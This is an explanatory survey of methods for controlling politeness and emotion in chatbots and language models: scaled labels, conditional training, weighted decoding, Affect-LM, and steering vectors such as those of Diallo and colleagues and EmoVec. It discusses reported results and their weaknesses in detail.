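In a separate study, again with 300 conversations, raters compared replies from the scaled label at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Niu and Bansal had also tested an earlier version with three unscaled labels, which were rude for scores from 0 to 0.2, neutral from 0.2 to 0.8 and polite from 0.8 to 1.

| Setting | Scaled label, rated by people (1 to 5) | Three separate labels, rated by people (1 to 5) | Scaled label, classifier score (0 to 1) |
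|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3.70 | 3.52 | 0.72 |
| Neutral | 3.15 | 3.09 | 0.48 |
| Rude | 1.19 | 2.93 | 0.25 |

With the scaled label, raising the score makes replies more polite. Going from 0 to 0.5 added 1.96 points and going from 0.5 to 1 added 0.55, and both increases are significant (p < 0.01). Because the steps are so uneven, a score of 0.5 is not perceived as halfway between the extremes.

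The 1.19 for rude replies is surprisingly low. It means at least 81% of the ratings were "Rude", the lowest on the scale. Yet the classifier's scores showed two equal steps, the version with separate labels scored only 2.93, and Niu and Bansal had excluded about ten very offensive swear words from what their models learned. A scaled label can specify the extreme end of the range, while a separate label covers everything between 0 and 0.2, including the car accident. That may account for part of the difference, but a misprint is also possible. If the figure is right, the model learned rudeness despite the lack of a signal.

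The requested politeness scores ranged from 0 to 1, but the classifier's scores for the replies ranged only from 0.25 to 0.72. Errors in the training scores would have this effect. If some of the replies labelled 0.95 are not really polite, the network learns to write a mixture of polite and less polite replies at that setting.

No one rated settings such as 0.25 or 0.75, so the evidence for continuous control comes from only three settings. In that test, raters judged replies only for politeness, so the finding that quality did not drop applies only to the polite setting. A rude answer to a friendly remark may well make less sense, as the Emotional Chatting Machine's angry replies did.

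### Levels of politeness in a prompt

An operator can now ask for a level of politeness in words. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, told three medium-sized open models to write at five levels of politeness, from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no politeness rather than rudeness. The models wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of data, not conversation, with 75 test cases for each task. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, compared the five versions in pairs. Labroo and colleagues then used rank correlation to measure how well the resulting order matched the requested one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

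For politeness alone, the average rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.98 for Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B, and 0.73 to 0.84 for Llama 3.2-11B. These models can therefore put five levels of politeness in nearly the right order without training on politeness scores. But rank correlation does not measure the size of the steps between levels, which may be as uneven as Niu and Bansal's.

Control usually weakened when the prompt also set a level of clarity. When that level varied at random, Gemma's correlation for politeness fell from 0.98 to 0.72 in stories and from 0.97 to 0.63 in descriptions of data. Llama's fell from 0.73 to 0.37 in descriptions but hardly changed in arguments. So a company that wants its assistant to be both polite and clear can't assume that settings that work separately will work together.

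## Control in training or control in word choice: Affect-LM and the PersonaChat experiments

Most of the systems described so far learned what a tone setting means from labelled replies, so they could write only the kinds of reply found in their training data. Weighted decoding instead adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. An operator can therefore push a tone as far as they like, even until the text stops making sense.

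*Affect-LM* (Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues, 2017) combines the two approaches. The model learns in training which words go with an emotion, and an operator later sets how strongly this affects the choice of each word.

### An emotion term in every word's score

Affect-LM is a plain language model rather than an encoder-decoder model, so it continues a text and has no separate message to answer. Ordinarily, such a model would give each word i in its vocabulary the score Uᵢ · f(c) + bᵢ. Here f(c) is the LSTM's summary of the text so far, Uᵢ is a learned vector for the word, and bᵢ is higher for common words. Affect-LM adds a term for emotion before the softmax:

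P(next word = i) = exp(Uᵢ · f(c) + β · Vᵢ · g(e) + bᵢ) / Z

Z is the sum of the same expression over all 10,000 words. The input e consists of five values, each zero or one, for positive emotion, negative emotion, anger, sadness and anxiety. A small network g turns e into 200 numbers, and Vᵢ is a second learned vector for word i. The product Vᵢ · g(e) is large if word i goes with the requested emotion, and this product is multiplied by the control strength β.

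The emotion labels come from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The sentence "i will fight in the war", for example, gets a 1 for anger and a 1 for negative emotion. This is keyword labelling, as in the customer-care chatbot, but here the program searches for keywords in the words that come before the one to be predicted. The network therefore learns which words tend to follow angry words, rather than what an angry reply looks like. The training text was 21 million words of telephone conversations between strangers, and only 3.8% of those words were emotional.

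Because the emotion term sits in an exponent, small changes in β can have large effects on word choice. As an invented example, suppose that at some point in a sentence "think" is 50 times as likely as "hate" when β = 0, and that the emotion term is 1.5 for "hate" and 0 for "think". "Think" is still 11 times as likely at β = 1 and 2.5 times as likely at β = 2. At β = 3, "hate" becomes 1.8 times as likely as "think", and at β = 5 it is 36 times as likely.

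At low settings, the language model still protects the grammar. Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a word that is nearly impossible after "going" stays rare even with a bonus. (Niu and Bansal's Fusion averages probabilities instead, and there the dialogue model can't rule a word out.)

With β = 0 the emotion term disappears, and Ghosh and colleagues treat this as the neutral baseline. They write that an infinite β would give only emotional words without any grammatical structure. But the formula implies that if the operator keeps e fixed, the model should end up repeating a single word as β grows. Vᵢ · g(e) then doesn't depend on the text so far, so the same word has the highest value at every step.

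The value of β has no absolute meaning, because training can scale the vectors Vᵢ up or down to suit whatever β it uses. Ghosh and colleagues compared values from 1 to 3 during validation but don't report which one they kept, so we can't tell how far a given setting is from the one used in training.

### Stronger emotion, weaker grammar

To test the control, Ghosh and colleagues had Affect-LM complete openings such as "I feel so" at different values of β, generating more than 200 sentences per emotion. Two crowdworkers rated each sentence on seven-point scales for grammar, five kinds of emotion, and how positive or negative it was overall.

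| Requested emotion | Effect of β on the emotion ratings | Where grammar fell significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | happiness ratings changed as intended | only at the highest β |
| Negative (general) | overall positivity changed as intended, but no specific negative emotion did | only at the highest β |
| Angry | anger ratings changed as intended, but raters didn't separate anger from sadness and anxiety | nowhere |
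| Sad | only sadness ratings changed, with β = 3 the best setting | at the two highest values |
| Anxious | anxiety ratings changed as intended, with β = 3 the best setting | at the two highest values |

The control clearly works, but the paper's claim that it does so "without sacrificing grammatical correctness" is too strong. The reported degrees of freedom imply that Ghosh and colleagues tested five values of β. These included 0, 1, 2 and 3, so 3 must have been one of the two highest. Sadness and anxiety were therefore most noticeable at a setting where the grammar had already suffered.

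Raters had trouble telling the negative emotions apart, and when Ghosh and colleagues plotted the model's vectors Vᵢ, angry, sad and anxious words also lay close together, while positive words formed their own group. This may be partly because every angry, sad or anxious keyword is also labelled as generally negative.

In *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation*, Goswamy, Singh and colleagues (2020) aimed to keep sentences grammatical as the emotion gets stronger. They built their system on GPT-2, a transformer from 2019.

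Counting emotional words would be a poor test of such a system, because a text consisting only of the word "hate" would score very well. Even measures of fluency can miss this kind of repetition. In one sample from Ahmed's experiments with *Don Quixote*, the model got stuck listing the rain on the narrator's skin and the salt on their lips. This text scored higher than the model's normal output on automatic measures of both fluency and closeness to the target style, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

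The emotion term hardly helped Affect-LM predict real conversation. On the telephone calls, perplexity fell from 37.97 to 37.89. The improvement was larger on more emotional material, such as video reviews of products (from 104.74 to 101.19). The Emotional Chatting Machine's simple version made much larger gains, but its labels came from the reply it had to predict, while Affect-LM's come only from earlier words.

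In the examples, the emotion setting again changed the content as well as the tone. Given the opening "Why did you", the model continued with "have a best friend" when set to happy, "miss your feelings" when set to sad, and "believe in divorce" with no emotion set. Nobody could rate whether these were appropriate replies, because there was no message to reply to, and Ghosh and colleagues left dialogue to future work.

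### Two methods in one chatbot

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, compared conditional training and weighted decoding in a multi-turn chatbot. They controlled repetition, specificity (whether a reply uses rare words), relatedness to the partner's last message, and how often the chatbot asks questions, but not tone. Still, they applied both methods to the same model, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

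The chatbot is an encoder-decoder model with two LSTM layers and attention. It was trained first on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two crowdworkers get to know each other while playing invented characters, who might be left-handed or love spring.

For conditional training, a program measures the attribute in every training reply and sorts the reply into one of several buckets. The bucket number z then joins the message X as an input, and training minimizes

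loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | X, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of words in the reply. Each value of z has its own learned vector of ten numbers. See and colleagues considered adding this vector to the end of the message or using it as the decoder's start symbol. It worked best when they attached it to the decoder's input at every step, which is also where the tone number enters the customer-care chatbot. Unlike that number, the vectors impose no order on the settings, so the network has to learn for itself that bucket 7 lies between 6 and 8.

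In weighted decoding, the program gives every possible next word v at each step the score

score(v) = log P(v | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ kᵢ · fᵢ(v)

Each feature fᵢ measures a property of the word, such as its rarity, and the operator chooses the feature's weight kᵢ. A positive weight makes words with that property more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. Affect-LM's formula has the same form, with β as the weight and a learned feature in place of a calculated one.

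### Rare words: a wide range against sensible replies

See and colleagues measure a word's rarity by the natural logarithm of R/c, where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in one reply out of ten gets 2.3, and one that appears in one reply out of 10,000 gets 9.2. They then rescale these values so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1.

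Weighted decoding uses this score as the feature. Conditional training sorts the training replies into ten equal-sized buckets by the average score of their words. The paper gives a set of example answers to the message "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment".

| Method and setting | Rare-word score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, −5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| Weighted decoding, 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
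| Weighted decoding, 3 | 18.3% | the same remark, plus a question about how long the person has studied |
| Weighted decoding, 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| Weighted decoding, 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu […]" |
| Conditional training, 0 | 16.8% | "Sounds like you are a great person!" |
| Conditional training, 4 | 18.4% | "That sounds like a lot of fun" |
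| Conditional training, 8 | 24.4% | "That sounds like a rewarding career!" |

Weighted decoding covers almost ten times the range, but its replies are nonsense at the top of that range and hardly count as replies at the bottom. The arithmetic is the same as with β. At a weight of 4, the probability of a word that scores 0.7 rises by a factor of 7 relative to a word that scores 0.2. At a weight of 10, the factor is 148, which is enough to outweigh the language model's own probabilities at most points in a sentence.

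Conditional training keeps replies sensible because every bucket contains real replies to real messages. This also limits the operator's control, since the highest setting can only make the model write like the tenth of replies with the rarest words.

Whether this limit matters depends on how far people themselves go, which See and colleagues' averages over many conversations help to show. The table below gives these averages, along with crowdworkers' ratings, from 1 to 4, of how often the chatbot made sense and how much they enjoyed talking to it.

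| Setting | Average rare-word score | Replies with a question | Made sense | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.212 | 29% | 3.68 | 3.04 |
| Chatbot without specificity control | 0.177 | 50% | 3.58 | 2.82 |
| Conditional training, 0 | 0.148 | 49% | 3.61 | 2.93 |
| Conditional training, 7 | 0.216 | 17% | 3.55 | 2.91 |
| Conditional training, 9 | 0.246 | 9% | 3.51 | 2.78 |
| Weighted decoding, −10 | 0.111 | 34% | 3.28 | 2.41 |
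| Weighted decoding, 4 | 0.212 | 46% | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Weighted decoding, 8 | 0.404 | 27% | 2.87 | 2.39 |

Conditional training has a narrower range than weighted decoding, but it includes the human level, so most of the extra range is unnecessary. The methods are equally safe at moderate settings and differ only at the extremes. With weighted decoding at 4 and conditional training at 7, the chatbot used rare words about as often as people do, and raters found it equally sensible with either method.

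The column on questions shows that conditional training at 7 reduced the share of replies with a question from 50% to 17%, while weighted decoding at 4 reduced it only to 46%. See and colleagues don't discuss this side effect. It probably occurs because questions consist largely of common words such as "do you" and "what", so few of them end up in the buckets for rare words. The network learned to write like the replies in the bucket, which shared other features besides rare words.

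The empathetic setting in the customer-care chatbot also introduced talk of repairs. A small weight on certain words may therefore change content less than a learned setting does, although learned settings are safer at high strengths. None of the studies here tests this for tone.

### Staying on topic

Relatedness is the attribute closest to appropriateness, because it concerns how well a reply matches the message. See and colleagues observed that their plain chatbot often ignored what people had told it and asked something like "Do you have any pets?" They tried to correct this with both methods.

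For weighted decoding, they computed

f(v) = cos(embedding of v, embedding of the partner's last message)

The cosine is near 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The embedding of the message is a weighted average of the embeddings of its words, so words such as "latte" get a bonus after a question about coffee. For conditional training, the researchers sorted the training replies into buckets by the cosine between the message and the whole reply.

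Conditional training failed to control how related a reply was to the message, as the network learned only a very weak connection between z and relatedness. See and colleagues conclude that the network can learn simple properties of the reply, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not relationships between message and reply.

This may be hard because of where z enters the network. The vector for a given bucket shifts the decoder's biases in the same way for every message. A fixed shift can easily make a question mark more likely, because the symbol is the same in every conversation. But to make a reply more related to the message, the shift would have to favor "latte" after one message and "lawyer" after another. The network would need to learn a setting that makes the decoder rely more on the message, and the ordinary training loss apparently did little to encourage this.

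Weighted decoding did raise relatedness. The paper's example is the message "Do you go get coffee often".

| Weight | Similarity to the message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.05 | "I am a musician." |
| 0 | −0.02 | "I do, when I am not playing the piano." |
| 5 | 0.40 | "I do, usually at starbucks." |
| 8 | 0.59 | "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." |
| 11 | 0.72 | "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." |

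At a weight of 5, the reply is arguably better than the plain one. At 8 it no longer quite makes sense, and at 11 it turns into a list of drinks. The feature rewards words from the same subject area as the message, but a reply can answer a message without them. The plain reply, for example, answers the question well, yet its similarity is slightly below zero because it goes on to mention a piano.

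People who talked with the chatbot didn't prefer the more related versions.

| Weight on relatedness | Average similarity | Listened | Made sense | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.42 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.06 |

This surprised See and colleagues, who had read 100 examples themselves and found the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner at a weight of 5. They suspect that crowdworkers are more bothered than the researchers by slightly nonsensical replies and less bothered by generic ones. In a later blog post, See adds that the more responsive chatbot mirrors people too much and makes false connections, such as taking "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, as a reference to Mickey Mouse.

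The choice of settings may also have mattered. People's replies in PersonaChat have an average similarity of 0.17, only slightly above the 0.14 of the chatbot with a weight of 0. The next setting that See and colleagues tested produced a similarity of 0.44, more than twice the human level. A weight of 1 might have helped a little, or at least done no harm. But the results do rule out the idea that an operator can fix an irrelevant chatbot by turning this control up.

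### A setting for the whole conversation

Conditional training succeeded most clearly at controlling questions. Weighted decoding relies on features of single words, so See and colleagues gave a weighted bonus to a list that included "how", "what", "who" and the question mark. A high weight produced replies such as "Who? When? How?", and a negative weight discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". The customer-care chatbot had the same problem with keywords like "happened".

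For conditional training, the PersonaChat experiments used eleven buckets, numbered 0 to 10, instead of labelling each reply as a question or a statement. Training replies were assigned at random so that i out of every ten replies in bucket i contained a question. Setting z to 3 therefore requests questions in about 30% of replies, and the network determines which replies contain them. The lowest and highest settings produced questions in 1.4% and 97.7% of replies.

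Because the setting is assigned at random, it multiplies the odds of a question by the same factor after every message. In PersonaChat, about 29% of people's replies contain a question, so z = 5 should multiply the odds by roughly 2.5. If people answer a message with a question 60% of the time, a well-trained network at z = 5 would do so 79% of the time. If people answer a message with a question only 5% of the time, the network would do so 12% of the time.

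The customer-care chatbot's empathetic setting, by contrast, calls for a keyword in every reply, even one about fees. Training with buckets that contain different shares of empathetic replies would let an operator request more sympathy overall, while the network produced it mostly in reply to complaints. None of the studies covered here has tried this for tone, but the method isn't specific to questions.

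Controls can interfere with one another. When See and colleagues penalized two-word sequences that the chatbot had used earlier in the conversation, the share of responses containing a question at the highest question setting fell from 97.7% to 79.7%, because most questions need a pair like "do you" or "what is". Exempting this setting from part of the penalty raised the share to 99.5%, but the chatbot then repeated itself more.

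### What people enjoyed

Over 100 crowdworkers talked with each of 28 versions of the chatbot for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation. Repetition was the main problem. Nearly half of the two-word sequences in the plain chatbot's replies had already occurred in its earlier replies, compared with 5% for people. Weighted decoding reduced this share to below 1%, and the enjoyment rating rose from 2.29 to 2.82. Conditional training did not help with repetition, because people seldom repeat themselves enough for a network to learn what the setting means.

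The other controls added less. The most enjoyable version scored 2.99 and asked questions in 66% of its replies, more than twice as often as people do. The best version with specificity control scored 2.96. Both scores are close to the human score of 3.04. See and colleagues conclude that controlling questions and specificity makes the chatbot more engaging.

These gains over 2.82 are only about as large as the uncertainty of the comparison, since each score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.11. A stricter ban on repetition might also have produced most of the improvement by itself. The chatbot with a relatedness weight of 0 differed from the 2.82 version only in having that stricter ban, and it scored 2.97 without any control of questions, specificity or relatedness.

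A separate test gives firmer support for using rare words. See and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. When weighted decoding controlled its specificity, the chatbot won 84% of the comparisons at a weight of 6 and 76% at a weight of 4. With conditional training, it won 56%, a smaller but still statistically significant lead.

No version seemed very human. When asked to rate whether they had talked to a person or a bot, crowdworkers gave real people 3.35 out of 4 and the best chatbot 2.62. All but one of these versions used beam search, which See has since noted encourages repetitive and generic text. Current chatbots usually sample their words instead, so the importance of repetition in these results partly reflects the methods of the time.

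### From rare words to tone

The findings that apply to tone are mostly the ways each method fails, because rare words and question marks aren't tones and the scores above don't measure how sympathetic a chatbot would seem.

Conditional training can't produce a tone that the training replies lack. If a company's agents are curt, a model trained on their tweets will at best sound like the least curt of them. The other main drawback, according to *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021), is that developers have to choose the control variable in advance and retrain the model for each new one. Weighted decoding avoids both problems, but it works only on words, and tone depends on more than word choice. For example, a bonus for "sorry" makes apologies more frequent but doesn't make them fit the complaint.

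The failure with relatedness is more worrying for empathy than for enthusiasm. A reply can be cheerful whatever the message was, but an empathetic reply has to respond to what the other person feels. Empathy is therefore partly a relationship between message and reply, which is the kind of attribute See and colleagues' network couldn't learn. The customer-care chatbot avoided this difficulty only because its labels depended on the reply alone. The network was small even for 2019, so its failure doesn't show whether a larger model could learn the relationship from better labels.

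Smith and colleagues also found that conditional training beat a decoding method, and their decoding method did not always save training time, which is the usual argument for such methods. For two categories of film review, the classifier that steered the finished model took 0.4 hours to train, against 10.5 hours for retraining the model itself. With 217 styles, the classifier took 13.5 hours and the full model 9.6, although the classifier needed far less memory. Smith and colleagues did expect the decoding method to allow gradual changes in strength, while a learned setting would offer only the strengths found in its training data.

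Newer forms of weighted decoding replace the word list with a classifier that judges the whole reply so far. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, describe the standard version for a reply with emotion t:

P(yₜₑₓₜ | X, t) ∝ P(yₜₑₓₜ | X) · P(t | X, yₜₑₓₜ)^λ

Here yₜₑₓₜ is the reply up to and including the word being considered. The first factor is the language model's probability for that text, the second is the classifier's probability that the text expresses the emotion, and λ is the control strength. Unlike Affect-LM's fixed bonus, the second factor depends on context, so the same word can count as angry in one sentence but not in another.

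In every experiment in which Shin and colleagues varied λ, more accurate emotion still came with worse grammar once λ was high enough. They attribute this to the fixed strength of the control, which stays the same even when the reply already expresses the emotion or the grammar allows only one word. When the language model is more uncertain about the next word, there is more room to choose an emotional one. In their measurements, this uncertainty was lowest for prepositions and among the highest for adjectives and interjections.

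Their method therefore recalculates the balance at each word. It raises each of the two factors to an extra power

α = 1 + 1 / (1 + H)

where H is the entropy of that factor's scores for the most likely words, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the language model is nearly certain of the next word, H is close to 0 and its α is close to 2, so its choice counts for more. Since α always lies between 1 and 2, the method can at most double or halve the relative weight of the emotion.

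The gains are correspondingly modest. Shin and colleagues tuned λ until the replies were as grammatical as the uncontrolled model's, then compared emotion accuracy. With a small dialogue model, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.8% according to a separate classifier. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Three raters scored the small model's replies from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.82 to 3.19 for emotion and from 2.75 to 3.15 for making sense. They rated about 60 replies per method, and the paper reports no significance test.

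Shin and colleagues also tried asking Llama 2 for the emotion in a prompt, and they conclude that decoding methods remain more useful. For emotion, they base this on comparing the prompted Llama 2 with the small dialogue model. When both methods were used on Llama 2, prompting achieved 76.3%, slightly more than weighted decoding with or without their improvement, and its grammar score was only half a point lower.

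## Steering vectors: adding emotion to a finished language model

A steering vector changes the network's calculation, whereas weighted decoding changes the scores of words after the calculation is finished. A program adds the vector to the model's activations, and a control strength sets how much of it is added, so an operator can make an emotion stronger or weaker without further training. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a company offers only through a website or a paid interface.

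### From labelled comments to a direction

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and kept 53,994 comments that fit one of the six emotions or a neutral category. Their model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

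They ran every comment through the model, recorded the activations at each layer, and averaged them by category. At any one layer, the vector for joy is

v(joy) = ā(joy) − (1/6) · [ā(anger) + ā(disgust) + ā(fear) + ā(sadness) + ā(surprise) + ā(neutral)]

where ā stands for a category's average activation. The subtraction removes what all the comments have in common, such as being short and informal, and leaves what sets the joyful ones apart. While the model writes, the program replaces each activation a with

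a + λ · v(joy)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 0.9 and 0.2 for joyful comments and 0.5 and 0.4 for the rest. The vector would be (0.4, −0.2), and at λ = 0.15 the program would add 0.06 to the first activation and subtract 0.03 from the second. The real layers have 4,096 activations each, and Diallo and colleagues steered all the layers at once with the same λ.

Computing a steering vector by averaging doesn't take many examples. The data had 19,440 joyful comments but only 881 for disgust and 814 for fear, yet disgust and fear were the easiest emotions to steer. In the Emotional Chatting Machine and the model with 217 styles, rare tones did worst because those networks had to learn from the examples how to write in each tone. Llama 3 could already write fearfully, so the comments were needed only to locate fear in its activations.

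### The same sum as in 2018, without the training

The customer-care chatbot also added a number times a fixed vector, t·w, at every word. But it learned w along with its other weights from replies labeled by tone, so training directly rewarded passionate replies at t = +1. Llama 3 was trained without v. The vector v captures how its activations differ when it reads joyful comments, and steering relies on the same difference to make it write joyfully.

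Steering doesn't always work, even when the model can express the emotion. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) computed emotion vectors for copies of one model saved at different points in training. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Earlier copies could already express anger when prompted to. She, Li and colleagues suggest that a model can represent anger well before its representations of angry and non-angry text are far enough apart along a straight line for a vector to move it from one to the other. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and stayed weak to the end. But the study used the same steering strength for every emotion, so a different strength might have helped the weak ones.

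Because the model was not trained with the vector, it has not learned to handle any value of λ above zero, whereas the chatbot had seen thousands of replies at +1. As λ grows, the steered model's activations move further from familiar ones, so one would expect sensible text at low strengths and a breakdown at some higher strength that only testing can find. Setting λ to 0 gives exactly the original model. Studies of steering can therefore compare steered text with the original model's output, a comparison that Hu and colleagues lacked because the keyword labels had still shaped their chatbot at t = 0.

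Strengths from different papers aren't comparable. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector added at all 32 layers builds up, and even a small λ has a large effect. Diallo and colleagues went no higher than 0.35 because larger values often badly degraded the text. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses emotion vectors to study how models judge and choose, reports that strengths of 20 to 40 worked best at two layers of a small Qwen model. The effect of a given strength also depends on the vector's length, which some researchers scale to 1 and others leave unchanged.

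### What 190 readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues say they were the first to have people judge how emotional steered text sounds. They gave the model 19 writing tasks, such as describing a typical day for a family in the 1980s or commenting on a customer's review of a business. For each task, the model wrote one text for every combination of six emotions and eight strengths. Ten native English speakers per task, 190 in all, rated these texts from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility. The table gives average ratings at seven of the eight strengths.

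| Steered toward | Rating | λ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | disgust | 0.75 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| | comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| Fear | fear | 0.85 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| | comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.84 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 | 4.11 |
| Anger | anger | 0.91 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
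| | comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.79 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Joy | joy | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | sadness | 1.35 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |

People clearly perceived five of the six emotions. Steering did not increase the sixth, surprise, which fell from 1.47 to 1.18. For joy and sadness, comprehensibility fell only slightly, at the highest steering strengths.

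Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15, which amplifies the emotion and leaves the text easy to understand. But the emotion is still faint at this setting. Disgust shows less than a third of its full increase, and fear about a third. Texts steered toward anger scored 1.63 for both anger and joy, because the model's default output is cheerful and the vector had only just offset that. An operator who wants a tone that readers can't miss has to raise λ into the range where text quality declines.

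The loss of comprehensibility depends on the emotion. At 0.25, fear is rated above 4 and comprehensibility falls by only about half a point. For disgust, going from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the disgust rating by 0.32 points but lowers comprehensibility by 1.89 points, so there is no reason to do it. Joy, the closest of the six emotions to the customer-care chatbot's "passionate" tone, had already reached 60% of its total rise by 0.15.

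Small bumps in these curves probably mean little. Each value averages 190 ratings of only 19 texts, so one or two odd texts can shift it, which may be why anger dips at 0.15. The raters were consistent as a group. Each saw the unsteered text six times, and the six sets of average ratings for anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness differ by less than a quarter of a point.

Diallo and colleagues also used a favorable model, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that they picked because it responded better to steering than the standard version in early tests. A company's assistant, which has usually been trained to stay polite, may be harder to steer toward disgust.

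The result for surprise is puzzling, because the data had 5,839 comments for it, more than for anger. The labels may be the cause, because the official scheme for reducing GoEmotions' 27 emotions to six puts confusion, curiosity and realization under surprise. An average over this mixture may point in no particular direction, or toward asking questions. The raters also hardly agreed about surprise. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.28, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions.

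### Anger that reads as disgust

Steering toward one unpleasant emotion also raised others. At λ = 0.25, texts steered toward anger scored 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust, and their sadness rating rose from 1.24 to 1.98. Texts steered toward disgust scored 2.97 for anger, about the same as texts steered toward anger. Steering toward fear raised sadness by about a point.

Diallo and colleagues attribute this to how people read, since someone who finds a text angry will often find it disgusted as well. That is surely part of the cause, but the way they computed the vectors would produce some spill-over by itself. For example, one direction in the activations might stand for unpleasantness, with a value of 1 for anger, disgust, fear and sadness and 0 for joy, surprise and neutral. To get the anger vector, they subtract the average of the other six categories, which is 0.5 in this direction,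 so the vector keeps half of the unpleasantness that anger shares with the other three. Subtracting only the average of disgust, fear and sadness would remove it and give a purer, though perhaps weaker, anger vector.

An automatic classifier did not show the rise in sadness that people noticed. When the model steered toward one emotion, the classifier's scores for the others mostly stayed level or fell. This is partly because its scores for all the emotions must add up to 1, so a text can't score very high on both anger and disgust. The scores still showed the confusion between these two. For texts steered toward anger, the anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5.

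Diallo and colleagues nevertheless consider automatic scoring a good substitute for human ratings, citing an average correlation of 0.776. In the abstract they describe this as agreement about text quality, but in the results section they calculate it from the emotion scores. They also compare only averages, eight per emotion, and any two curves that rise with λ will correlate strongly. The correlation therefore doesn't measure whether the classifier and the raters agreed about individual texts.

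### The family that lost its washing machine

Diallo and colleagues' examples seem to show steering changing the facts of a text as well as its style, although they describe style as a light filter under which "the facts stay the same". In the unsteered description of a family in the 1980s, the father has an office job, breakfast is bacon and toast, and everyone laughs at *The Cosby Show* in the evening. Steered toward anger at 0.2, the model describes a family that can't afford new clothes, a desk or a washing machine. Steered toward sadness at 0.35, it describes a father who works long hours in a factory for little pay.

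This is harmless in a story, and arguably good writing, but in customer service it would be the same fault the 2018 chatbot had when, on its empathetic setting, it promised repairs that nobody had ordered. The raters could not have flagged it, because they judged only whether a text was easy to understand, and all the versions of the family's day are clear.

The source of the vectors may contribute. Joyful and angry comments on Reddit differ in subject as well as tone, so an average over angry comments will partly reflect the topics people there are angry about. Wang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by keeping emotion words out of all their input texts, so that any difference in activations had to come from the emotion the model was expressing, not from what it had read.

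### EmoVec: two answers to the same question

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, tried to keep subject matter out of their emotion vectors by comparing answers to the same question. Their method, EmoVec, starts from 1,280 everyday scenarios, 160 for each of eight emotions. In one, your partner has spent much of your shared emergency fund without asking, and the question is how you feel inside. The model answers twice, once when told to avoid all emotional language and once when told to express anger vividly. Because the situation is the same, the difference between the two average activations should consist mostly of anger. The researchers used half of the scenarios to build the vectors and the other half to test them.

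GPT-4o scored each steered answer for emotion from 0 to 100, and for how well it kept the meaning of the unsteered answer. The second measure of preserved meaning is the cosine similarity between the two answers' sentence embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Strength α | Emotion (0 to 100) | Embedding similarity | Same meaning, according to GPT-4o (0 to 100) |
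|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.54 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.50 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.19 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The unsteered answers in the first row (α = 0) get a perfect score because they are compared with themselves. But the model chose its words partly at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ. Nobody measured by how much, so much of the drop between α = 0 and α = 5 may have nothing to do with steering. The later rows are safer to compare. From α = 5 to α = 50, emotion rose by 11.7 points and GPT-4o's rating of preserved meaning fell by 13.8.

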